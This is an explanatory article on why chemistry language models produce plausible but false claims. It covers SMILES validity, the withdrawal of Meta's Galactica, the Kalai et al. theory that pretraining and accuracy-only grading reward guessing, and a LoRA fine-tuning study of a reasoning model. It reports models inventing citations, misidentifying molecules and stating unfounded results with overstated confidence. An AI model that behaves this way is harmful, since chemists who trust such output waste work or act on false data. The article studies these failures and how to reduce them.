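# Reliability of specialised scientific language models: plausible but false claims in chemistry

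## What is a plausible but false claim in chemistry?

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Chemists use such models to describe molecules, suggest new ones, plan syntheses and search the literature. Some of the output is wrong in ways a reader can easily miss, such as a molecule that cannot exist, a reaction that would not happen or a reference to a paper that does not exist. Researchers call such an output a hallucination, meaning a plausible statement by a language model that is false or has no basis in its sources. Some also use the term "plausibility-validity gap" for the difference between how sound an answer looks and how sound it is. Chemistry is well suited to studying this problem because a program can check many chemical claims against the molecule's structure.

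### The models

Developers usually train a chemistry model in at least two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a fragment of text) in a very large body of text. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to make the correct token slightly more likely. In fine-tuning, developers train an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as questions about molecules paired with answers. The existing model is called the base model of the fine-tuned one.

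A reasoning model is a language model that has learned to write out intermediate steps before its answer, and the text of those steps is called its reasoning trace. A trace about a synthesis might list the reactive parts of the target molecule, compare two places to cut it, and then name the starting materials.

### Molecules as text

The most common way to give a molecule to a language model is SMILES, a notation from the 1980s that writes a structure as a line of characters. Letters stand for atoms and an equals sign for a double bond. Parentheses enclose a side branch, a pair of matching digits marks the two atoms whose bond closes a ring, and lower-case letters mark atoms in an aromatic ring such as benzene. The string normally omits hydrogen, because a reader can work it out from each atom's valence, the number of bonds the atom forms. Daylight's *SMILES Tutorial* lists the normal values,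 including four for carbon and two for oxygen. For example, `CCO` is ethanol. Its first carbon has only one bond in the string, so it must also be bonded to three hydrogens.

Aspirin is written as `CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O`. The middle part, `c1ccccc1`, is a ring of six carbons. An acetyl group is attached through an oxygen on the left, forming an ester, and a carboxylic acid is on the right. The ester and the carboxylic acid are functional groups, small arrangements of atoms that react in much the same way in any molecule. The ChEBI database entry *acetylsalicylic acid* therefore lists aspirin under both benzoic acids and phenyl acetates.

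The same molecule can be written as many different valid SMILES strings. PubChemLite's *Aspirin* entry, for instance, has `CC(=O)OC1=CC=CC=C1C(=O)O`, with the double bonds of the ring written out. Chemists often check whether two strings represent the same molecule with RDKit, an open-source toolkit that converts a molecule's different SMILES strings to one standard, "canonical" form. RDKit is also a common first check on a model's output. It returns a molecule if it can build one from the SMILES string, and otherwise gives an error message and an empty result. It can also search a molecule for functional groups and calculate some of its properties.

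Retrosynthesis is planning how to make a molecule by working back to simpler starting materials, ideally ones a laboratory can buy. The plan for aspirin can be a single step. Cutting the ester bond leaves salicylic acid, which chemists turn into aspirin with acetic anhydride.

### Five levels of correctness

If someone asks a model for the structure of aspirin and a way to make it, the answer can be right up to a certain level and wrong at the next.

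| Level | What it requires | An answer that gets this far and no further |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | A program can parse the string | `CC(=O)(C)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O`, in which one carbon has five bonds |
| Chemically valid | Every atom has a permitted number of bonds | `CC(=O)Oc1ccc(cc1)C(=O)O`, a real compound but not aspirin |
| The right molecule | The structure is the one the question asked for | Aspirin's own string, with advice to heat benzoic acid in acetic acid |
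| A feasible route | A chemist could reasonably carry out the steps | Salicylic acid and acetic anhydride, on paper only |
| Confirmed by experiment | Somebody made the substance and identified it | None: this is the last level |

An answer can also fail at the first level, with an error that a parser can detect without using any chemistry. For example, deleting the digit that closes the ring in aspirin's SMILES string gives `CC(=O)Oc1cccccC(=O)O`. The documentation of another open-source toolkit, Open Babel's *SMILES format using Smiley parser (smy)*, lists this error as an "unmatched ring bond", alongside unmatched parentheses.

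Recognising the error in the five-bonded carbon does take some knowledge of chemistry. Its string has balanced parentheses and a closed ring, but an extra carbon is attached to an atom that already had four bonds. RDKit's documentation shows the program rejecting an oxygen with three bonds for the same reason. People make this mistake too. A user asked on the RDKit mailing list why the program rejected a molecule that was easy to draw and seemed to have the correct number of bonds. Paolo T. (2018) pointed out in *Problem getting valence* that one carbon had five, counting its hydrogen. RDKit returns the same empty result for an unreadable string and an impossible atom, so a single "validity" figure based on that result usually merges the first two levels.

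Validity in this sense is a weak condition. The string `OOOOOOOOOO`, which represents a chain of ten oxygen atoms, is valid because each oxygen has two bonds, but the compound is too unstable to store.

The string in the table's second row is a subtler case because it describes a real compound that suppliers sell, 4-acetoxybenzoic acid. This compound has aspirin's two functional groups, but on opposite sides of the ring instead of on neighbouring carbons. PubChemLite's *4-acetoxybenzoic acid* entry gives the same formula as aspirin's, C9H8O4, and the same mass to five decimal places. The compound would therefore pass a check of its formula, and also a check for an ester and a carboxylic acid. But it is a different substance, which melts at 193 °C according to Fisher Scientific, while Sigma-Aldrich's *Aspirin* page gives 134–136 °C for aspirin. Distinguishing the two requires comparing their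 whole structures, for instance by canonical SMILES.

A synthesis route can also be false even when its molecules are valid and its atoms balance. Benzoic acid and acetic acid are both valid molecules, and their atoms add up to aspirin plus one molecule of hydrogen, but heating them together does not make aspirin. The acetate would have to displace a hydrogen directly from the ring, and nothing in the mixture makes that happen. The usual route starts from salicylic acid because it already has an oxygen in the right place.

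Even a good route on paper remains a prediction, because a wet reagent or a competing reaction can spoil it and may leave the chemist with the wrong product. A melting point near 135 °C would be modest evidence that the product is aspirin, while one near 193 °C would be a reason to suspect the isomer. *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation* (Kumar, Kumar and Lagun, 2026) ranks the evidence about whole systems similarly. The weakest evidence is that a model reproduces strings from a test set. Checks of atom balance and molecular validity are stronger, followed by expert judgment of routes, new experiments, and finally chemical analysis and independent replication.

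### Kinds of false claim

The levels are used to grade an answer about one molecule and its synthesis. False claims in prose are more varied, and five kinds recur in chemistry: a wrong structure, a wrong property, a reaction that would not work, overstated certainty and an invented citation.

Cook and Masala (2026) give clear examples of the first two in *Trustworthy Molecular AI*. They gave three language models the SMILES strings of 451 antibacterial and antimicrobial compounds and scored the models' descriptions separately for grammar and for chemistry. One compound was acetic acid, the acid in vinegar. LLaMA, a general-purpose model, identified it as formaldehyde, which has one fewer carbon atom, in text that received a perfect grammar score of 1.000. TxGemma, a model for therapeutic applications, identified it correctly but scored 0.808 for grammar. One compound proves little about which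 model is better, and Cook and Masala call their grammar scores heuristic, but the example shows that a wrong description can receive a higher fluency score than a right one.

For properties, they looked at logP, which measures how a compound divides between an oily solvent and water. TxGemma gave a logP value in 94.2% of the relevant outputs, with an average error of 2.56. Because the scale is logarithmic, that means the ratio was wrong by a factor of about 370. By comparison, the predicted values in PubChemLite for aspirin and its isomer differ by 0.3. Cook and Masala checked TxGemma's values against RDKit calculations rather than measurements, which probably explains some of the error but hardly most of it.

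A reaction can be unworkable even when every molecule in it is acceptable, as in the benzoic acid proposal above. Kumar and colleagues note that a model predicting the product of a reaction can write a readable string that breaks atom balance, meaning that atoms appear or vanish. A program can catch this error by counting atoms. Judging whether a balanced reaction would run is harder and often requires a chemist.

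Overstated certainty is a fault in the strength of a claim more than in its content. "This route gives aspirin in 90% yield" is a claim at the fifth level. If nobody has run the reaction, the route may have reached only the fourth, and the claim is unfounded even if the reaction later works. An invented citation is the easiest of the five kinds to define, since the paper either exists or does not. It is also particularly harmful, because a careful reader would use the references to check everything else.

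All five kinds can conflict with either what the user supplied or facts outside the conversation. The formaldehyde error contradicts the prompt, which included acetic acid's structure, so a program can detect it by comparing the description with the string. "Aspirin melts at 193 °C" contradicts an outside fact that can't be checked from aspirin's SMILES string, so somebody has to look the value up. Cook and Masala use both sorts of check. They compare structural claims with features that RDKit computes from the input, and technical terms with DrugBank, a drug database. The DrugBank comparison is less conclusive, because a term missing from the database may be false or may just not be covered.

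An answer can also be faithful to the prompt but factually wrong. For example, a user might paste in the string for 4-acetoxybenzoic acid, call it aspirin and ask for a summary. A model that accepts the label is faithful to the prompt but wrong about the molecule, and it would have to contradict the user to be correct.

### Galactica

In November 2022 Meta released a language model for science on the open web, and many people saw this kind of error for the first time. *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) describes the model, which Meta pretrained on 106 billion tokens, 83% of them from 48 million papers. The rest included code, reference works and databases, with two million chemical compounds among them. The researchers wanted to know whether a model trained on a curated scientific corpus could do better than other models of the time, which learned largely from unfiltered web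 text.

Meta took the public demo down on 17 November, after three days, but left the model available to researchers. Vice's *Facebook pulls its new AI for science because it's broken and terrible* reported that users had found the model crediting real scientists with papers that did not exist. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, tried it and called its answers "wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative". Academics writing in The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* asked about their own fields and got the right vocabulary with the wrong details, such as features of one algorithm assigned to a related one. They also objected to its "supreme overconfidence", and suggested that scientific papers, which are biased towards positive results, were part of the cause.

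The paper's own results showed some of this. In one test, the model had to supply the missing reference at 1,869 places in scientific papers. The largest version, with 120 billion parameters (weights), got 36.6% right, compared with 8.2% for the best conventional search method. Taylor and colleagues presented this as a success, and Galactica was more accurate, but it made a different kind of error. A search method picks from an index of existing papers, so even its wrong answers are real papers. Galactica generated a title and an author's name as text, so it could cite a paper that didn't exist.

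A chemistry test in the same paper shows that a model can produce a valid chemical name for the wrong molecule. The model was given the SMILES strings of 17,052 compounds and had to produce their systematic names, which a program converted back into structures for comparison. The largest version named 39.2% correctly, and 9.2% of its names were invalid, which leaves about half as valid names for the wrong molecule. A version about ninety times smaller, with 1.3 billion parameters, named only 2.5% correctly, though just 12.0% of its names were invalid. The larger version was therefore much more accurate but only slightly better at producing valid names.

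Accounts differ on why Meta withdrew Galactica. Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Goujon (2025), in *Galactica's dis-assemblage*, attribute the withdrawal to strong hallucinatory tendencies or underwhelming performance. Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice-president for AI research, blamed a gap between public expectations and the state of the research. In VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023), she added that the model hallucinated less than others because of its scientific training. The Galactica paper weakly supports this claim. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on health, law, finance and other subjects, the largest Galactica model scored 26%, while OPT, a larger general model from Meta, scored 21%.

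Meta's model card, reproduced on Hugging Face's *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)* page, describes the model as "often prone to hallucination" and warns that training on good academic text does not eliminate the problem, especially for obscure concepts that few papers cite. Chemistry has many such concepts. PubChemLite lists 63,621 references for aspirin and three for 4-acetoxybenzoic acid.

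## Why do language models state false things that sound right?

In pretraining, a language model learns to produce likely continuations of text, which may be false. Hanada explains in *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) that when the model lacks the answer, the most probable continuation still reads smoothly and sounds confident.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech give a mathematical account of this observation (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). They argue that pretraining leads to false statements even if the training text contains none, and that many remain after later training because the usual tests reward guessing. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

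### The Is-It-Valid bound

The theory starts from a set of plausible strings, which excludes gibberish. Each string is either valid (in the set V), such as "Aspirin melts at about 135 °C", or an error (in the set E), such as "Aspirin melts at 193 °C". "I don't know" counts as valid. A pretrained model outputs each string with some probability, and its error rate, err, is the total probability of the strings in E. The training text comes from a separate distribution of real text, which the theory assumes is free of errors.

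Kalai and colleagues compare generating a string with a task that looks easier, which they call Is-It-Valid. Half of the strings in this test come from real text and are therefore valid. The other half are random picks from E. The task is to label each string as valid or an error. Any language model can do this if one reads off the probability it gives to the string and labels the string valid when that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. The share of wrong labels is err_iiv. The main result is then:

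err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid strings divided by the number of errors, which is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. The requirement here is weaker and concerns only the strings to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. δ is the difference between the total probability of these strings under the model and their total probability in real text.

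For example, suppose that chemical texts report the melting points of 100 compounds equally often, and that each compound has 200 plausible values, only one of which is true. There are then 100 valid statements and 19,900 errors. The training text gives the correct melting points of 60 compounds. A well-calibrated model gives those 60 true statements a total probability of 0.6. It can name the other 40 compounds but has no information about their melting points, so it spreads the remaining 0.4 evenly over the 8,000 plausible statements about them, giving each a probability of 1 in 20,000.

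That is just under the threshold of 1 in 19,900, so the model labels all 8,000 statements as errors. It is wrong about the 40 true ones, which make up 20% of the Is-It-Valid test. The bound is therefore 2 × 0.2 − 100/19,900 − 0, or about 39.5%. The model's actual error rate is 39.8%, because 199 of every 200 statements it makes about an unfamiliar compound are false.

The general proof treats the two ways of mislabelling a string separately. If the model labels an error as valid, it gives that string a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice the string's weight in the test. If it labels a valid string as an error, the string is below the threshold. A calibrated model gives the strings below the threshold about as much total probability as they have in real text. The valid strings among them can have a combined probability of at most |V|/|E|, so the rest goes to errors. The proof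 holds even if the training text contains no false statements. Real training text contains falsehoods that models can repeat, so Kalai and colleagues expect actual error rates to be higher.

The model in the example could avoid every error by repeating only the 60 statements from its training text. Their total probability would then be 1 instead of 0.6, so δ would be 0.4 and the bound would fall below zero. But this model would predict new text poorly, and pretraining tends not to produce such a model. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the training loss (the quantity that pretraining reduces) when one scales the probabilities of all the strings above the threshold up or down together. If the slope is not zero, some rescaling would lower the loss, so training tends to bring δ close to zero. They also cite OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which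 the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

### Facts seen once

The oldest part of the theory, from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024; first posted in November 2023), deals with facts that follow no pattern. One of its examples is a sentence about a named person eating a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. Suggesting "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful in a phone keyboard. But if a model writes whole sentences of this kind with realistic probabilities, nearly all of them will be false, because no rule determines who ate what.

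To estimate how often this happens, Kalai and Vempala used a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a fifth of the entries in a random collection of facts are facts that appear there only once. Then the next fact collected has about a one-in-five chance of being new. A calibrated model gives unseen statements roughly as much probability as the unseen facts have in real text. It can't distinguish the true statements from the many false ones, so most of that probability goes to false statements.

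The later work extends the result to models that receive questions and can answer "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions. The percentage is a share of all training examples, so a famous birthday counts every time it appears. The full result subtracts δ and two other terms from the 20%. The first is only about half a percentage point for birthdays, because each has 364 wrong alternatives. The second is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. It is about 1.5 percentage points for 100 million examples but nearly 12 for one million, so "at least 20%" is a good approximation only for very large training sets.

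Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can have an error rate close to the share of facts that appear only once in its training data, so the estimate is not needlessly pessimistic. Nearly all country capitals appear many times, so for them that share is around zero, and models rarely get them wrong. According to Kalai and colleagues, experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the relationship.

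Melting points illustrate this. Aspirin's appears in many catalogues and textbooks, while that of an intermediate made for one student's thesis may appear in a single experimental section. Nobody has measured what share of the melting points in a training set are such one-off reports. If it were 20%, the theory would predict false values for at least about 20% of questions, provided that users asked about compounds in the same proportions as the text reports them. The predicted rate would be higher for a chemist who asks mostly about rare compounds.

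Melting points don't fit the theory perfectly, because they are not wholly arbitrary. A model could learn from other compounds to roughly estimate the range from a compound's structure, so only the exact figure is arbitrary in the way a birthday is. Reaction yields may fit the theory's assumption better, since they depend on details such as how dry the solvent was and how carefully the chemist purified the product.

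Invented citations are harder to explain in this way. Kalai and Vempala point out that authors and publishers advertise papers, so even an uncited paper tends to appear on a CV, an institution's website and several indexes. Few references should therefore appear only once in the training data, yet models, including Galactica, have often made references up. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the cause may be limited capacity, because the weights that store titles must also store everything else.

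### Rules that a model fails to learn

Some errors occur where a rule exists but the model represents it badly. The simplest example in Kalai and colleagues is the trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s that predicts each word from the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of…" and "He lost it and was completely out of…" with "her mind" or "his mind". Both sentences stop at "out of", so the model gives the same probabilities to the two endings in each case. If the sentences are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time, however much text it learns from. The general bound replaces err_iiv with the lowest misclassification rate that any model of the given type could reach.

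The same problem occurs in SMILES, though this example is also an illustration and not from the paper. Suppose the unfinished strings are `C1CCCC` and `CCCCC`, and the possible endings are `C1` and `C`. The first string has an open ring and needs `C1`, which gives cyclohexane. The second needs `C`, which gives hexane. Swapping the endings leaves an unmatched ring digit in both. A model given only the last two characters gets `CC` both times, so it too must fail at least half the time if the two strings are equally common.

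To count bonds, a model also has to use characters from further back in the string. In `CC(=O)(C)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O`, the impossible version of aspirin, the `O` after the second bracket gives the second carbon a fifth bond. But the two characters before that `O` are `C)`, which don't show the earlier double bond.

Modern models can use thousands of earlier tokens, so their errors more often arise because training has not produced a good version of the rule. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, though the word has one. This is partly because such models receive words as tokens, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, and not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out letter by letter in its reasoning trace and counted reliably. A chemistry model whose tokens cover several SMILES characters could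 have similar trouble with bonds and rings. Galactica's naming errors probably also come from a poorly learned rule, since a systematic name follows from the structure by fixed rules.

The remedy for an error depends on its cause. Better training or written-out reasoning can improve counting, but neither can supply the melting point of the student's intermediate if the training text lacks it. The model would have to look up the value or decline to answer.

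### How far the bound reaches

The bound treats each string as either valid or an error, but real answers often mix true and false claims. Kalai and colleagues count an answer with any falsehood as an error, regardless of how many falsehoods it contains or how serious they are. A melting point off by one degree counts the same as one off by sixty. The result on facts seen once also assumes that each fact has only one written form and that questions come from the same distribution as the training examples. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where these assumptions fail.

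The definition of a hallucination matters more in chemistry than for birthdays. *Innovation* (2026), a follow-up to the 2024 theory, uses a framework in which a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia. By that definition, a correct prediction about a molecule nobody has made yet would be a hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues avoid this problem by defining errors as falsehoods, but their clearest results still concern facts that a model cannot work out. Chemists often want models to make predictions that somebody could work out, at least in part.

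The inequality holds for any model, including one that searches a database or abstains, but it may be uninformative for such a model. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that has a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This system never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated as a model of real text, so its δ is large and the bound allows an error rate of zero. They therefore reject the view that hallucination is inevitable in all language models. The bound explains why a newly pretrained model makes false statements, but it does not set a minimum error rate for a finished chemistry assistant.

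Search can supply a fact that a model's weights lack, but how the model responds to a failed or misleading search still depends on its training. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models with retrieved passages and an instruction to abstain when appropriate. The instruction failed when the passages were misleading.

### Why later training leaves the problem in place

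After pretraining, developers train a model further to follow instructions and give useful answers. This post-training includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and receives scores for them. Several post-training methods reduce hallucination, though fine-tuning on facts that are new to the model can increase it. In a talk on the paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala said that post-training could in principle eliminate hallucination.

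Kalai and colleagues argue that language models still state plausible falsehoods because of the way researchers grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore has an expected score of 0.1, compared with zero for abstaining, and guessing is better whenever the chance of being right is above zero. They examined ten influential tests, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine graded answers as either right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, on which "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations.

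Grading by accuracy alone can hide large differences in how often models make errors. Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and did not answer the rest. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, even though it made nearly four times as many errors. If each correct answer earned a point and each error lost one, the average scores would be −0.56 for o4-mini and −0.05 for GPT-5-mini. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess every time, GPT-5-mini got slightly more right (21.8% against 20.2%), so its lower accuracy in the ordinary test resulted from abstaining.

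How test scores affect a model's behaviour is less clear. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. However, developers use scores to choose between training methods and model versions. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) distinguishes this selection from training, and argues that changing how a test is graded affects training only where developers also use the test as training data. Human preferences may also contribute. Hanada notes that people who rate answers tend to reward what they want to hear, which can favour a fabricated answer over an unwelcome truth.

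### A penalty for wrong answers

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to take points away for errors and to tell the model so in the question. The examiner chooses a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points. If a model has a probability c of being right, the expected score of answering is:

c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t)

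This is positive exactly when c is greater than t. With t = 0.75, an error loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint misprints this as 2, and the Nature version gives 3.) Someone who is 50% sure should expect 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 point from answering, so they should abstain. Someone who is 80% sure should expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2 points, so they should answer.

| Threshold t | Cost of an error | Expected score at 50% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
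|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −4 | −1 |

Examinations such as the American SAT once penalised wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating such penalties openly, so that a single model can guess freely in a quiz but hold back when somebody is about to order chemicals. They also suggest building the penalties into the tests that developers already compete on, because separate hallucination tests have attracted little attention.

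The Nature version includes an experiment on whether penalising errors in grading would change which methods developers have reason to adopt. In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, with and without a safeguard. With the safeguard, the model answered each question twice, judged whether its answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. This reduced errors in all four models, but under ordinary grading it also reduced accuracy, for GPT-5 from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore have rejected the safeguard. With a stated penalty of one point per error, it raised all four scores, for GPT-5 from 0.18 to 0.30.

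### Would changed grading be enough?

In the same experiment, however, all four models had negative average scores when the stated penalty was 3 or 9 points and there was no safeguard. They would have done better by never answering. The models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but not nearly often enough. Developers had not trained these models for such tests, so the result shows only that announcing a penalty is insufficient by itself.

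Training with the penalty has had mixed results so far. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) uses the t/(1−t) rule as a reward to train one model to follow whatever threshold the user states. It describes an earlier attempt that failed, apparently because varying the threshold across its full range made it hard for the model to learn a consistent strategy. It also cites an argument that no single model has the capacity to suit every penalty.

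Even a model that responds perfectly to the penalty needs a good estimate of its chance of being right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses an equivalent scoring rule, notes that the rule provides an incentive but does not ensure a good estimate. If a chemistry model assigns 90% confidence to routes that work half the time, a threshold of 75% will not stop it from proposing them. There is some evidence that models have a usable signal of their confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-4o abstained more often when its internal confidence was low. Without being given a threshold, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%.

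A penalty for false claims works only if the grader notices them. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) inserted clinically meaningful false claims into answers from three medical tests that score answers against a list of criteria. Most often the score stayed the same, and sometimes it rose. In chemistry, missed errors are less of a problem for claims about structure than for claims about whether a reaction would run.

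When graders catch errors, counting them can change which system ranks first. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial tasks, compared scores before and after an audit for hallucinated claims. A system based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lost 7.58 points and fell from first place to fourth, while one based on GPT-5.6 Sol lost 0.27 points and rose from fifth to first. This supports the argument about selection, since a developer or customer who relied on the unaudited ranking would have chosen a system that made more false claims.

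Companies may not want models that abstain more. In *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT*, Xing argues that weighing uncertainty takes much more computation than guessing, and that the business incentives behind consumer AI work against reducing hallucinations. These objections matter less in a laboratory, where following a false synthesis can waste a week, while an "I don't know" only sends the chemist back to the literature.

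## How is a reasoning model fine-tuned into a chemistry assistant?

Better grading gives developers a reason to reduce false claims, and one common way to do so in chemistry is to fine-tune an existing model. Malikussaid and Nuha (2025), of Telkom University in Indonesia, describe one such project in detail in *Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap*. The "plausibility-validity gap" is their term.

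The study fine-tuned two models from the French company Mistral AI: Ministral-8B, a general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters, and Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion. As the researchers expected, the reasoning model gained more from chemical training. After fine-tuning, 97.4% of the molecules it wrote were chemically valid and 74.4% of its synthesis routes were judged feasible. However, the study can't show that reasoning caused the difference, and some of its figures contradict each other.

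### The training examples

The training data covered molecular properties and chemical reactions. For the properties, the researchers took 10,000 compounds from ChEMBL, a database of bioactive molecules, and 3,500 from the American, European and Indonesian pharmacopoeias, which are official standards for medicines. For the reactions, they took 12,000 from US patents, 5,000 from a commercial database and 3,000 from journals. They then removed the 8% of entries they could not reliably correct, which left 30,820 examples, about 60% of them on reactions. Some of the reaction data described whole routes to a target compound, including documented failures with explanations.

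Each example has an instruction, an input and the expected output. The instruction might be to suggest reagents for making a target, with the SMILES strings of aspirin and salicylic acid as the input. The output would name acetic anhydride and the conditions. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce such outputs token by token, by the same method as in pretraining. The format has no separate field for a reasoning trace, and the researchers do not say whether the expected outputs included one.

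The researchers used 85% of the examples for training, 10% for choosing settings and 5% for testing. The split was "scaffold-aware", meaning that molecules with similar cores all went into the same part. Aspirin and 4-acetoxybenzoic acid, for example, are both built on a single benzene ring. If one were in the training set and the other in the test set, a model could score well by making a small change to a memorised answer. The researchers also kept reactions with the same product together. Even with both precautions, some of the test molecules may have been in the data used to pretrain Mistral's models.

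This data set is small for the purpose. *Training Chemical Plausibility-Aware Large Language Models for Single-Step Retrosynthesis* describes a 2026 model trained on about 45.6 million verified reactions, roughly 2,500 times the number of reaction examples in this data set.

### Low-rank adaptation

Fine-tuning all 24 billion weights of a model takes a lot of memory, so the researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to some of them.

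Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices. If W is one of these matrices, LoRA replaces it with:

W' = W + (α/r)BA

Training changes only two thin matrices, B and A. If W has 4096 rows and 4096 columns, B has 4096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4096 columns, so their product BA is the same size as W and can be added to it. The number r, called the rank, was 16 here. W contains 4096 × 4096 = 16,777,216 weights, while B and A together contain 16 × (4096 + 4096) = 131,072, which is 128 times fewer.

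This saving restricts the form of BA, because each of its 4096 rows must be a mixture of the 16 rows of A. LoRA therefore relies on the assumption that a model can learn a new subject through a fairly simple change to its weights. The constant α scales that change. BA is multiplied by α/r, which is 2 with α = 32 and r = 16. B starts as all zeros, so at the beginning of training the model behaves exactly as it did before.

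The researchers applied LoRA only to the attention matrices in each layer, which let the model draw on earlier tokens when it processes the current one. The other matrices, which hold most of the weights, did not change. The trained addition, called an adapter, was about 101 megabytes for Magistral Small, compared with 48 gigabytes for the model. Training went through the data eight times and took about 300 hours on eight NVIDIA B200 processors.

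Raising the adapter's rank from 16 to 64 increased validity from 97.4% to 98.1% and feasibility from 74.4% to 74.5%, both within the margin of error. Lowering it to 8 reduced feasibility to 70.3%. An ordinary adapter uses the same weights for every molecule. *MoRA (2025)* describes a variant in which a second network generates new low-rank weights for each molecule the user asks about.

### Results on 500 tasks

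The researchers tested both models on 500 tasks from the test set, before and after fine-tuning. In 100 tasks the model had to make a simple change to a molecule, and in 150 it had to improve a property such as solubility. In another 100 it had to propose a single step of retrosynthesis, and in the last 150 it had to propose a route of several steps.

A program checked whether each answer followed the required format, and RDKit helped check whether its molecules were valid. Feasibility applied only to the 250 retrosynthesis tasks. A feasible route had to use reactions with precedents in the literature, compatible reagents, reasonable conditions and obtainable starting materials, in a sensible number of steps. Programs checked the straightforward cases, and chemists judged the complex ones.

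| Model | Correct format | Valid molecules | Feasible routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B, before | 49.2% | 45.7% | 24.2% |
| Ministral-8B, after | 75.3% | 73.2% | 45.6% |
| Magistral Small, before | 54.0% | 50.6% | 26.6% |
| Magistral Small, after | 96.3% | 97.4% | 74.4% |

Fine-tuning improved both models on every measure, by much more than the margins of error. But even the best model proposed an infeasible route about a quarter of the time, although nearly all its molecules were valid. Nobody tried any of the routes in a laboratory, so "feasible" here means the fourth of the five levels of correctness, a route that works on paper. The check on starting materials was even weaker, because it relied on what the model had learned about which compounds are commonly sold rather than on a supplier's catalogue.

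The 97.4% also shows less than it may appear to. Half of the tasks asked for a new or modified molecule, and none of the three measures covers whether the molecule did what the user wanted. A model asked for a more soluble version of a drug could return a valid but less soluble one without being marked down.

The result also depends on a long prompt that the researchers developed for VALID-Mol, their earlier system for checking model output. They gave every model this prompt, which contained instructions to reason first, chemical rules such as correct valence, and warnings about common mistakes. With a minimal prompt, the fine-tuned Magistral Small's validity fell to 72.1% and its feasibility to 51.2%. A chemist who types an ordinary question may therefore get results closer to these. Without fine-tuning, the same change of prompt reduced validity from 50.6% to 15.7%.

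Some of the most useful results come from training Magistral Small on only part of the data:

| Training data | Valid molecules | Feasible routes |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 97.4% | 74.4% |
| Reactions only | 93.5% | 69.4% |
| Properties only | 96.8% | 52.6% |
| All except multi-step routes | 97.1% | 54.3% |
| A random-sized tenth (3,082 examples) | 84.3% | 47.1% |

Training on reactions improved feasibility but hardly affected validity. This makes sense, since a model can learn from any set of correct SMILES strings that carbon forms four bonds, but not which reagents react with which groups. More surprisingly, leaving out the 4,599 multi-step examples did almost as much harm as leaving out all 18,406 reaction examples.

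Malikussaid and Nuha conclude that the models learned format first, then validity, and feasibility last. Their training records only partly support this. After the first of eight passes through the data, Magistral Small had made about 60% of its eventual gain in validity, 50% in feasibility and 41% in format. These shares are approximate because the starting scores come from the test set and the later ones from the validation set. Feasibility had the lowest final score, but it did not improve more slowly than format.

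### Errors in long routes

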